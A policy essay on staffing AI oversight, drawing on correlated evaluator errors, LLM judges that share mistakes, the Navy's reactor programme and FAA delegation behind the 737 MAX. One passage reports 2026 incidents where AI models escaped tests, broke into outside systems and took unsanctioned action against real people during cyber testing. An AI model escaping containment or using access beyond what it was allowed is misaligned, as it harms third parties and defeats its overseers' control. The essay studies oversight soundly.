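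A second check is still useful. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs. For the AI-written programs, Ron and colleagues found that the average fell from 387 failures per million cases to 131. But some of Knight and Leveson's trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one team will perform.

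How a team reaches its conclusions matters too. The joint-miss formula assumes that a fault counts as found if either evaluator finds it. A team that reports only what most members agree on could discard the findings that an outsider was there to provide. Littlewood and colleagues note that where two out of three versions must agree, using different methods can make a system worse. Keeping people apart to preserve their differences also has a drawback. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft partly because that would have restricted communication between engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements.

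### Can a diverse team beat a more able one?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that under certain conditions a team of randomly chosen, capable people will beat a team of the best individual performers.

Their main evidence was a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, tried them in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a team, the next solver started where the last one had stopped, until no solver could find an improvement. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck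 at the same points.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, but in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it was false as stated, because it didn't rule out two points having the same value. She argued that the corrected version was trivial. The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, and that whenever one gets stuck, another can make progress. It follows almost immediately that a random group large enough to include every kind of solver will succeed. The "best" group consists of copies of the single best solver, so it sometimes fails. An employer can't hire copies of one applicant, so the theorem offers little guidance on recruitment.

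Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, and she concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defended part of the original result. In their version, with teams of nine, the random team won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. They reported that an extra condition about ties repairs the theorem, and that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. But they found a different problem with how people had used the simulation. Because every point had an unrelated random value, the solvers that did best on one circle had done so by luck and had no advantage on the next. When Grim and colleagues made nearby points similar in value, skill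 began to carry over from one problem to another, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse ones.

AI evaluation looks more like this second version, because someone who has learned to spot a misleading training record can use that skill on the next model, at least until methods change. *Diversity trumps ability* is therefore a poor rule for staffing an overseer, though the simulation illustrates how a team of top performers can all get stuck at the same point. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

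*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies of real groups found diversity mattered more when groups had to estimate a quantity, while ability mattered more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Many evaluations involve both kinds of task, but as a rough guide, these findings would favour insiders for interpreting training records and a more varied group for estimating how likely people are to misuse a model.

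The kind of difference among evaluators also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls demographic, institutional and disciplinary diversity "vital for unearthing blind spots". Hong and Page's argument was about differences in how people approach a problem, which may not match differences in who they are. Knight and Leveson's results from two universities suggest that institutional diversity alone may not be enough. Disciplinary diversity seems more promising, because a biologist and a bank examiner have learned to look for different things.

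### Signs of shared blind spots in AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have measured whether different AI evaluators tend to miss the same faults. There is also no well-documented public case in which several outside bodies tested the same model and all missed the same dangerous fault. Such a case would be hard to recognise because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, published accounts of models sometimes leave out how outside evaluators did their tests, or even who they were.

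The same paper does find a lot of overlap in what evaluators examine. Evaluators concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. They pay less attention to how a company manages risk or whether its staff feel able to raise concerns. Most can only query a model from outside, as a customer would. Several evaluators could easily miss the same weakness in a company's decisions, mainly because none of them had looked for it and partly because developers hadn't given them the access they needed. Hiring people from other fields would help with the first problem but not with access.

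The evidence on threat models is less clear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and that two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk while imagining different attackers. That counts against the idea that everyone in the field has the same threat model. But companies and evaluators usually don't publish their threat models in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much these differ or which attackers all of them leave out.

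Accidents in the summer of 2026 are better evidence of a shared sense of what is normal. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations by agents in a cyber test at the UK institute. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

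Ciaran Martin, who came to the subject from cybersecurity and founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these failures were different but that in each case nobody was monitoring the tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, who works in AI evaluation, called the institute's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but had a reservation about the lack of purpose-built monitoring.

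This contrast may show less than it seems to, because Martin was speaking after the accidents and a competent AI evaluator might have made the same criticism beforehand. The organisations may also have known that monitoring was desirable and put it off to save time or money. The institute had some protection, since its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The contrast still matters, because security staff raised the alarm and a rule that seemed obvious to Martin had not become standard practice at four organisations at the forefront of AI testing. Anthropic has since built a system that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

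### Judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured correlated errors in the AI models that evaluators use as tools. Evaluators often have more transcripts than they can read, so they use a language model to judge them, as Souly and colleagues did in the UK institute's sabotage study. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same answer:

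effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about five independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons between AI systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't justify that conclusion.

Using better models may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. One of a developer's models may therefore be an especially poor check on another. Using a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*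 (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, though some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

These figures describe software, so they don't give the value of r for human evaluators. They are still relevant to human teams, because two overseers with very different staff will share some mistakes if both rely on the same model to read their transcripts.

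If several teams examined the same models, planted faults could show how strongly evaluators' misses are correlated, as well as how much one evaluator finds. Suppose there were 100 faults and two teams each missed ten. If the teams were independent, they would be expected to miss only one fault in common. With a correlation of 0.6, they would be expected to miss six or seven in common, a difference large enough to show up in most trials of that size. Making 100 realistic faults would be a lot of work, and covering training records would require developers' help. The people planting the faults could also plant only the kinds they had thought of. If they had the same background as the evaluators, the experiment would leave out the faults that all of them were most likely to miss.

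## A state that trains its own experts: the US Navy's reactor programme

An overseer that wants experts without a developer's background could train them itself. The US Navy has trained its own nuclear reactor experts since 1948. Its Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, designs the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers, hires companies to build them and checks the companies' work. Charles Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* credits the programme with both the technical competence and the authority for oversight. People who think a public body can know as much as the industry it supervises often cite Naval Reactors as proof.

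### How the Navy acquired the knowledge

In 1946 nobody had built a reactor that could drive a ship. Captain Hyman Rickover went with several officers and civilians to a government laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn the basics of reactor technology. Two years later he became head of a new Nuclear Power Branch. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), he staffed it with people who had studied at Oak Ridge, others who had served in the Navy, and top engineers straight from college.

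The branch then learned alongside its contractors. Westinghouse worked on a reactor cooled by pressurised water, and General Electric on one cooled by liquid metal. The Navy sent a submarine to sea with each type of reactor. The first, the Nautilus, sailed in 1955. Because of its experience with the second, the Navy used pressurised-water reactors in every later nuclear ship.

Rickover's group learned from a government laboratory before any company had a business in ship reactors, so the state never had to catch up with industry. AI developers, by contrast, built up their knowledge privately. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls this lack of state involvement a departure from the history of earlier technologies.

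### Recruiting engineers and keeping them

A NASA study of the programme (2003) found that most headquarters engineers begin as naval officers with good technical degrees. Three senior staff and then the director, a four-star admiral, interview each candidate. Recruits commit to five years, including six months at a reactor engineering school that gives everyone the same grounding. After five years, the best can stay as naval officers or civil servants.

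Rickover used his interviews to test character as well as knowledge. Jimmy Carter, who applied as a young officer, recalled Rickover asking whether he had always done his best at the Naval Academy. Carter admitted he had not, and Rickover asked why not. Yang writes in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* that Rickover interviewed every officer who entered the programme until the end of his career.

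The same publication reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover argued for long service. He thought people who treat a post as a stepping stone neglect the country's long-term interests, and complained that too many "spend their entire lives looking for the next job". He was writing about government managers in general, but the point applies to the revolving door, because an engineer who expects to stay has less reason to please a contractor.

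Long service also makes training worth the cost. Suppose that every engineer stays for W years and needs T years before they can judge a contractor's work alone. An office of N engineers must then hire N/W people a year, and the share who are fully trained is

(W − T) / W

Suppose an office has 300 engineers who each need two years of training. If they stay for ten years, the office needs 30 recruits a year and 80 per cent of its engineers are fully trained. If they leave after three years, it needs 100 recruits a year and only a third are fully trained.

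### Judging the contractors' designs

In 2003 the programme's headquarters had about 380 staff, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 people worked in its field offices. The programme's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, employed about 5,500 people to do the detailed design work, and now employ nearly 8,000. Headquarters could never have repeated all their calculations, so its specialists judge the contractors' proposals against technical requirements that headquarters sets.

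Several specialists with overlapping responsibilities look at each problem. If a pump fails, for example, the pump section, the fluid systems section and the officer responsible for the ship all get involved. Critical decisions need the agreement of every relevant technical manager as well as the programme manager.

When headquarters wants one laboratory's calculations checked in depth, it can ask the other laboratory to do it. In 2003 a subsidiary of Bechtel ran Bettis and a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran Knolls. A single contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, now runs both, so this check may be less independent than it was then.

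Naval Reactors also keeps its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. In 2003 it had about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. The head of each field office wrote to the director every two weeks and spoke to him privately at least as often. The contractors' general managers also wrote to the director, so he could compare their accounts with those of the field offices. Heads of field offices came from headquarters and often went back to top jobs there, which gave them a reason to care more about headquarters' opinion than the shipyard's.

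When a shipyard tests a new reactor, representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the laboratory and Naval Reactors must all agree on the procedures and results. Any of them can stop a test that looks unsafe.

Engineers who joined young and attended the same school could easily share blind spots. Naval Reactors tries to counter this by requiring managers to look for objections when nobody has raised any. Between 1996 and 2003 it also gave more than 5,000 people a seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which managers had launched despite engineers' warnings. These practices probably help people speak up about doubts they already have, but are less likely to help with a fault that nobody trained in the programme would think of.

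### The director's eight-year term and two posts

President Reagan set out the programme's structure in Executive Order 12344 in February 1982, the year Rickover retired. Under the order, one director heads the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and so controls the laboratories as well as the technical side of the Navy's nuclear work. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

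The director's term is eight years. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end or extend it if both agree, and the director has direct access to each of them. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force until Congress changes it. Under another provision of the Code, the director also serves as a deputy administrator in the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

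The US centre that tests frontier models has had no such stability. In 2026 it lost one director after four days and the next after about three months. A fixed term would not have guaranteed that either director kept the job, but an official is harder to remove if two departments have to agree. Eight years is also long enough for a director to face the results of early decisions.

### The safety record and the comparison with NASA

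American nuclear-powered ships have travelled more than 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* reports that the programme had accumulated more than 7,700 reactor-years by August 2025. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The programme reports that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

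The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, but it doesn't count either as a reactor accident. Investigators thought that flooding had probably caused the Thresher's reactor to shut down, which left the submarine without propulsion as it sank. So the record doesn't rule out that a reactor contributed to a disaster.

Even thousands of reactor-years without an accident leave some uncertainty. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is

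P(no accidents) = e^(−λn)

With n = 7,700, this chance falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 1 in 2,600. The programme had 97 reactors at the end of 2024, so the record is barely compatible with one accident in the fleet every 26 years.

Staffing doesn't fully explain the programme's success either. NASA's team pointed out that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly to faults, whereas a fault in a space shuttle could quickly become catastrophic. But choosing such a reactor design is also a sign of competence.

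The best-known comparison of the reactor programme with another organisation followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that NASA's leaders had dismissed the strike as a maintenance problem before anyone had analysed it. They had come to accept foam strikes because they happened so often.

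The board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and compared NASA with Naval Reactors and two other safety programmes. Staff cuts and outsourcing had stripped NASA of "layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" that it had once used for safety oversight. NASA had also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Naval Reactors had kept its knowledge through long terms, rotation between headquarters and the field, and written records of the reason for every technical requirement.

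The board also praised the Navy for giving control of technical requirements to people other than the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Those people can then refuse to waive a requirement even when a project is running late, which gives them some independence from the managers although they all work for the same organisation.

The comparison has limits as evidence. The board chose Naval Reactors because it had succeeded, and didn't look for programmes that had the same practices and failed. NASA's own study relied on meetings with Naval Reactors staff, and one of the programme's officials helped verify the study's account. The evidence about NASA is stronger, because the board investigated in detail how a public body can lose the ability to oversee its contractors.

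### Designing, buying and regulating the same reactors

Admiral Bill Houston, the current director, told a Senate committee that Naval Reactors exercises "sharply focused regulatory oversight" of all aspects of its own programme. It also designs and buys the reactors, and has to deliver them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review the reactor designs for new classes of ship. NASA's team found no other independent outside assessment of reactor safety. Rickover had called it essential to have an independent source check his work.

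Naval Reactors is much more independent of its contractors than of the pressure to make its own programme succeed. In 2003 it paid its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. Many key suppliers relied on it for a large part of their business, which they would have put at risk by defying it. It also had no rival trying to launch a reactor first. But the Navy wants its new Columbia-class submarines on patrol from 2031, so a director who stopped work over a safety problem would be delaying their own programme.

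AI overseers don't have this power as customers. Developers sell to businesses and consumers around the world and could survive without any one government's contracts. A well-trained AI overseer would need legal powers to get the information that Naval Reactors gets by running the programme.

Congress chose a different structure for civil nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. By the early 1970s critics accused it of neglecting safety, and at hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own laboratories questioned reactors' emergency cooling. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Naval Reactors went with the research side and kept its combined role.

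The combined role may have worked better in the Navy partly because the Navy would suffer directly from an accident. Its crews live beside the reactors, and its ships need permission to enter foreign ports. The Atomic Energy Commission was promoting reactors that other people would own and live near. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals is closer to the commission's position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, could face the same conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it.

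The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the old commission's regulatory staff, so the break-up didn't require new experts. Congress had changed the staff's duties, but they kept their training, habits and professional friendships. Separating an overseer from a promoter resolves conflicting duties much faster than it changes shared assumptions.

### Rickover's gifts and the 2014 exam cheating

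In 1985, three years after Rickover retired, Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built nuclear submarines. A Navy board valued the gifts, which included jewellery, at $67,628 over 16 years. Rickover said they had never influenced his decisions. This is easier to believe because he had been one of the company's harshest critics, but the gifts still made him look less independent.

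Rickover ran the programme for more than 33 years. Staying so long removed the temptation to please a future employer, but it also gave him time to build personal ties with contractors and a position that few people in the Navy could challenge. Directors after him are appointed for eight years, which keeps some of the benefits of long service while limiting these risks.

In 2014 the Navy found that sailors at its nuclear training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to a qualification exam for instructors. The cheating had probably begun in 2007, and the Navy learned of it when a sailor reported it. The Navy removed at least 34 sailors from the programme. Nobody has linked the cheating to a reactor accident, but Naval Reactors was known for its inspections and had missed it for about seven years. A state that trained its own AI evaluators would have good reason to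 let an outside body examine them.

### What an AI version would need

In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, proposed a Navy AI office modelled on Rickover's. It would have one accountable leader, train its own people and offer them extra pay and interesting problems. They wanted military personnel, rather than companies, to oversee AI weapons. But they expected companies to keep leading AI innovation, and the office's training would mainly teach sailors to operate AI systems safely, which takes less knowledge than judging how a developer trained a frontier model.

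Yang, a former AI policy adviser at the Department of Energy, argues more broadly from Rickover's example that government projects succeed when talented people take responsibility for them and stay. Others reject nuclear precedents for government control of AI because the industry already has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of workers. The industry's size is a good argument against expecting a state to take over AI development as it once controlled nuclear research, but a weaker one against training a few hundred overseers.

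The payroll would be large for an evaluation body but small by the standards of Naval Reactors. At $350,000 each, the middle of METR's advertised range, 300 engineers would cost $105 million a year, more than ten times the US centre's budget. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors in the 2026 fiscal year, though that money also pays for research, design and facilities. Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, so Congress would probably have to allow exceptions.

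Naval Reactors keeps its costs down by recruiting people before they have much experience. An AI agency could do the same, but it would struggle to keep them because civilian AI engineers could leave for a developer as soon as they were trained, whereas naval officers can't simply resign during their five years.

Trainees would also need models to train, and far more computing power than learning the basics requires. If they learned the latest practice this way, that would disprove the claim that only developers can teach it. But a state that built its own frontier models would become a developer itself, with a product to defend and dangerous systems to control.

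The 1974 break-up suggests a way to limit that conflict. A public laboratory could train models and people, and a separate regulator could hire from it. Former Naval Reactors staff have similarly worked for the federal board that oversees safety at the Energy Department's defence nuclear sites. The AI regulator would get staff who had trained large models but never worked for a company it oversees. They might still be lenient towards the public laboratory's models, so someone else would have to test those.

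The programme's long timescale may be the hardest thing to copy. Rickover's branch needed almost seven years to get the Nautilus to sea. Recruits who started a five-year apprenticeship in 2027 would finish it in 2032, after developers had replaced their models many times. Reactors change more slowly, so engineers' knowledge of them lasts much longer. The Navy developed 27 reactor plant designs in its first 55 years, and it expects the reactors in its Virginia-class submarines to run for 33 years without refuelling.

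An AI programme would therefore need its staff to keep training new models throughout their careers. Some of what they learned early on, such as how to design an experiment or how scoring procedures go wrong, would stay useful, but their knowledge of a particular training method might be out of date within a year or two.

A government could start faster by hiring developers' former staff as teachers. They would pass on some of their assumptions, but they wouldn't have to judge their old employers' models. Their first students could help with evaluations under supervision within a year or two, well before they could interpret training records alone. For the models released in the meantime, the state would still have to rely on people whom developers had trained.

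## Company employees who act for the regulator: aircraft certification

A state that can't train enough experts can also use industry's experts without hiring them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every airliner design made in the United States, and it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the approval work on its behalf. They stay at the company, which continues to pay and manage them. Few overseers have closer ties to the firm they are checking. The arrangement seemed to work for decades, until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months.

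### How delegation works

A manufacturer with a new design applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. Certification plans set out which rules apply and which tests or analyses will show that the aircraft meets them. The FAA decides which approvals to keep and which to delegate. Company engineers then run the tests and write up the results. For the approvals the FAA has kept, one of its engineers judges whether the evidence shows compliance. For delegated approvals, a company employee called an authorised representative makes that judgement for the FAA. Finally, the FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate.

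Every aircraft that leaves the factory also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate issuing this certificate too. A mistake in it affects one aircraft, rather than every aircraft of that model as with a type certificate.

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The usual justifications are that the agency has too few staff and that a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than any official could. Other countries' regulators delegate for the same reasons.

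At first the FAA appointed engineers individually as its representatives. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the agency created Organization Designation Authorization, which was fully in place by 2009. Under this system the FAA authorises companies, and experienced companies appoint and manage their own units of representatives. Boeing's unit had about 1,500, who dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to spare the specialists a stream of separate inquiries. An engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

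The FAA meant to delegate certification work on designs that were low-risk or well understood, and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87 per cent. These included safety documents for new flight-control software that the FAA had originally kept for itself.

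### Forty-five overseers for 1,500 representatives

After the crashes the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. According to their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general later counted 42 people in the office.

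That comes to about 33 representatives for each member of the office, or 62 for each engineer. The engineers also had to judge the items that the FAA had kept. If each engineer worked 1,800 hours a year and spent half of them on oversight, that would have left about 14 hours a year for each representative. The office didn't need to check every representative equally, because many worked on parts of the aircraft that posed little danger, but with so few staff it had to know which work to check most closely. The inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

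Delegation can also cause the shortage of expertise that is used to justify it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought that FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. An engineer who spends ten years reading summaries of other people's work learns less than one who does the work, and is less able to take it over later. In a later survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

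### What Boeing's representatives knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft.

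MCAS relied on just one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. That sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's representatives had known about several related problems. The House committee described four cases in which they could have told the FAA more than they did.

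| Period | What representatives knew or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One approved a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system | Boeing staff had feared that a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training |
| 2015–2018 | Several knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result catastrophic | Nobody told the FAA, because no rule required it |
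| 2016 | One asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing found no real breach of requirements, made minor adjustments and didn't tell the FAA |
| 2017 | One knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the fleet | Boeing went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers |

Boeing disputed the first of these. One of its lawyers wrote that the staff involved had agreed to keep calling the software MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the staff would use that name inside the company but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

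In another case, a representative asked how a false sensor reading would affect MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. So individual representatives had noticed that MCAS might act on bad data, that it might do so repeatedly, and that a pilot might respond too slowly. Together, these concerns nearly describe both accidents, but nobody with the power to delay the aircraft seems to have connected them.

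The FAA's test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. The FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know, and it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual while Boeing was making the software more powerful. The office that oversaw Boeing's representatives had delegated the relevant approvals, and Boeing neither updated the certification plans nor notified the office. Neither the office nor the training group learned of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

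Even a diligent reader would have struggled to understand MCAS from Boeing's documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found its description scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. Boeing's summary of the hazards reached the FAA too late to influence the design and left out important assumptions.

A concern can get lost this way even if nobody sets out to hide it. If it has to pass through k people, and each independently passes it on with probability s, the chance that it arrives is

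P(arrives) = s^k

If each person passes a concern on 70 per cent of the time (an invented value for s), a concern that must go through a representative, an adviser, a manager and an FAA contact reaches the right specialist 24 per cent of the time. If the representative could telephone the specialist directly, it would get there 70 per cent of the time.

### Failures to understand and failures to report

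The simulator result looks like a problem with the reporting rate in the earlier formula. Representatives knew about the result, which cast doubt on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Pressure from the company could explain why they didn't report it, but the committee also thought they had taken too narrow a view of their duties. Even someone who didn't fear their manager might not have disclosed a result that no rule required them to report.

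Separate evidence of pressure comes from Boeing's November 2016 survey of its representatives, which more than 520 answered. Among those who replied, 39 per cent said they had experienced what they perceived as potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of those who didn't reply had felt any, the total would still be about 200 people, or roughly one in seven of the unit. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to Congress that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure, but that doesn't help much if many of them were afraid to report it. The survey can't show whether pressure affected any decision about MCAS.

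The FAA itself failed more in understanding the software. *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (AINonline, 2021) reports the inspector general's conclusion that limits in the agency's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA first analyzed the software in detail in January 2019, almost two years after it had certified the aircraft. Its engineers didn't understand MCAS partly because they hadn't heard about the redesign, and partly because the agency had delegated the work from which they would have learned about it.

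Boeing's 787, which entered service in 2011, had a different problem. Someone in government understood the danger of a battery fire and spoke up, but the FAA didn't act on the warning until after batteries had failed. A former FAA engineer told Congress that a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided that the batteries met the requirements without a container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s failed, with fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

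That case weakens, but doesn't refute, the idea that more FAA involvement would have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This seems plausible because the dependence on a single sensor was an obvious thing to question once explained. But the test pilots' silence about the redesign suggests that the right person would have had to be involved, and managers would have had to be willing to listen.

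The House committee went further and blamed regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The international team didn't use the word capture, but it agreed about the thin staffing, the signs of pressure on representatives and the FAA's poor grasp of MCAS. Those findings are therefore much safer to rely on than the committee's verdict on the FAA's motives.

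### The case for keeping delegation

American commercial aviation became far safer even as the FAA delegated more and more. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years to 2018, and between 2010 and 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline.

The safety record is weaker evidence that delegation helped. Better engines, cockpit warnings, pilot training and air traffic control all improved safety over the same years. The American figures also leave out both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. A long run without accidents can also hide a decline in oversight, since a new model takes years to go from certification to heavy use. The House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

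Replacing company representatives with officials would also be expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. At that rate, $180,000 per employee, replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives would cost $270 million a year. The actual cost would probably be lower, because many of them also do ordinary engineering for Boeing. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so a fee on manufacturers could have covered the cost.

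The FAA would have more trouble finding the people than the money, because most engineers who know how to certify a Boeing aircraft work for Boeing, and it would have to hire many of them. Boeing managers could then no longer hold back these engineers' promotions, but moving to the FAA would not undo old friendships or shared assumptions.

The international team concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety, provided that the regulator stays engaged and oversees it properly. It didn't ask for delegation to end. On that view, the FAA went wrong by delegating more than it could supervise and by delegating something new.

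### The 2020 law and the 2024 expert panel

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve individual representatives, as it did before 2005, and assign its own staff to advise them. The law bars company supervisors from interfering with representatives' work and protects representatives' right to contact the FAA directly. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also examine a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain critical approvals.

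These changes address most of what went wrong with MCAS, particularly the excuse that no rule required disclosure, but they don't change who pays the representatives.

Rebuilding the FAA's own ability to oversee Boeing took longer than passing the law. Two months after it passed, the inspector general found that the agency still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs and was struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Closer FAA involvement had not always kept the agency's work independent of Boeing either. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the 737 MAX's recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing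 had misjudged during the original certification.

The law also set up a panel of outside experts to examine safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, more than three years after Congress had banned interference with the representatives, and found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety. Boeing had reorganised how it managed its representatives, which left fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. But they still depended on the company for their income, and the panel thought managers could retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

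### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024, a few weeks before the expert panel reported, a cover over an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the cover for repairs and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

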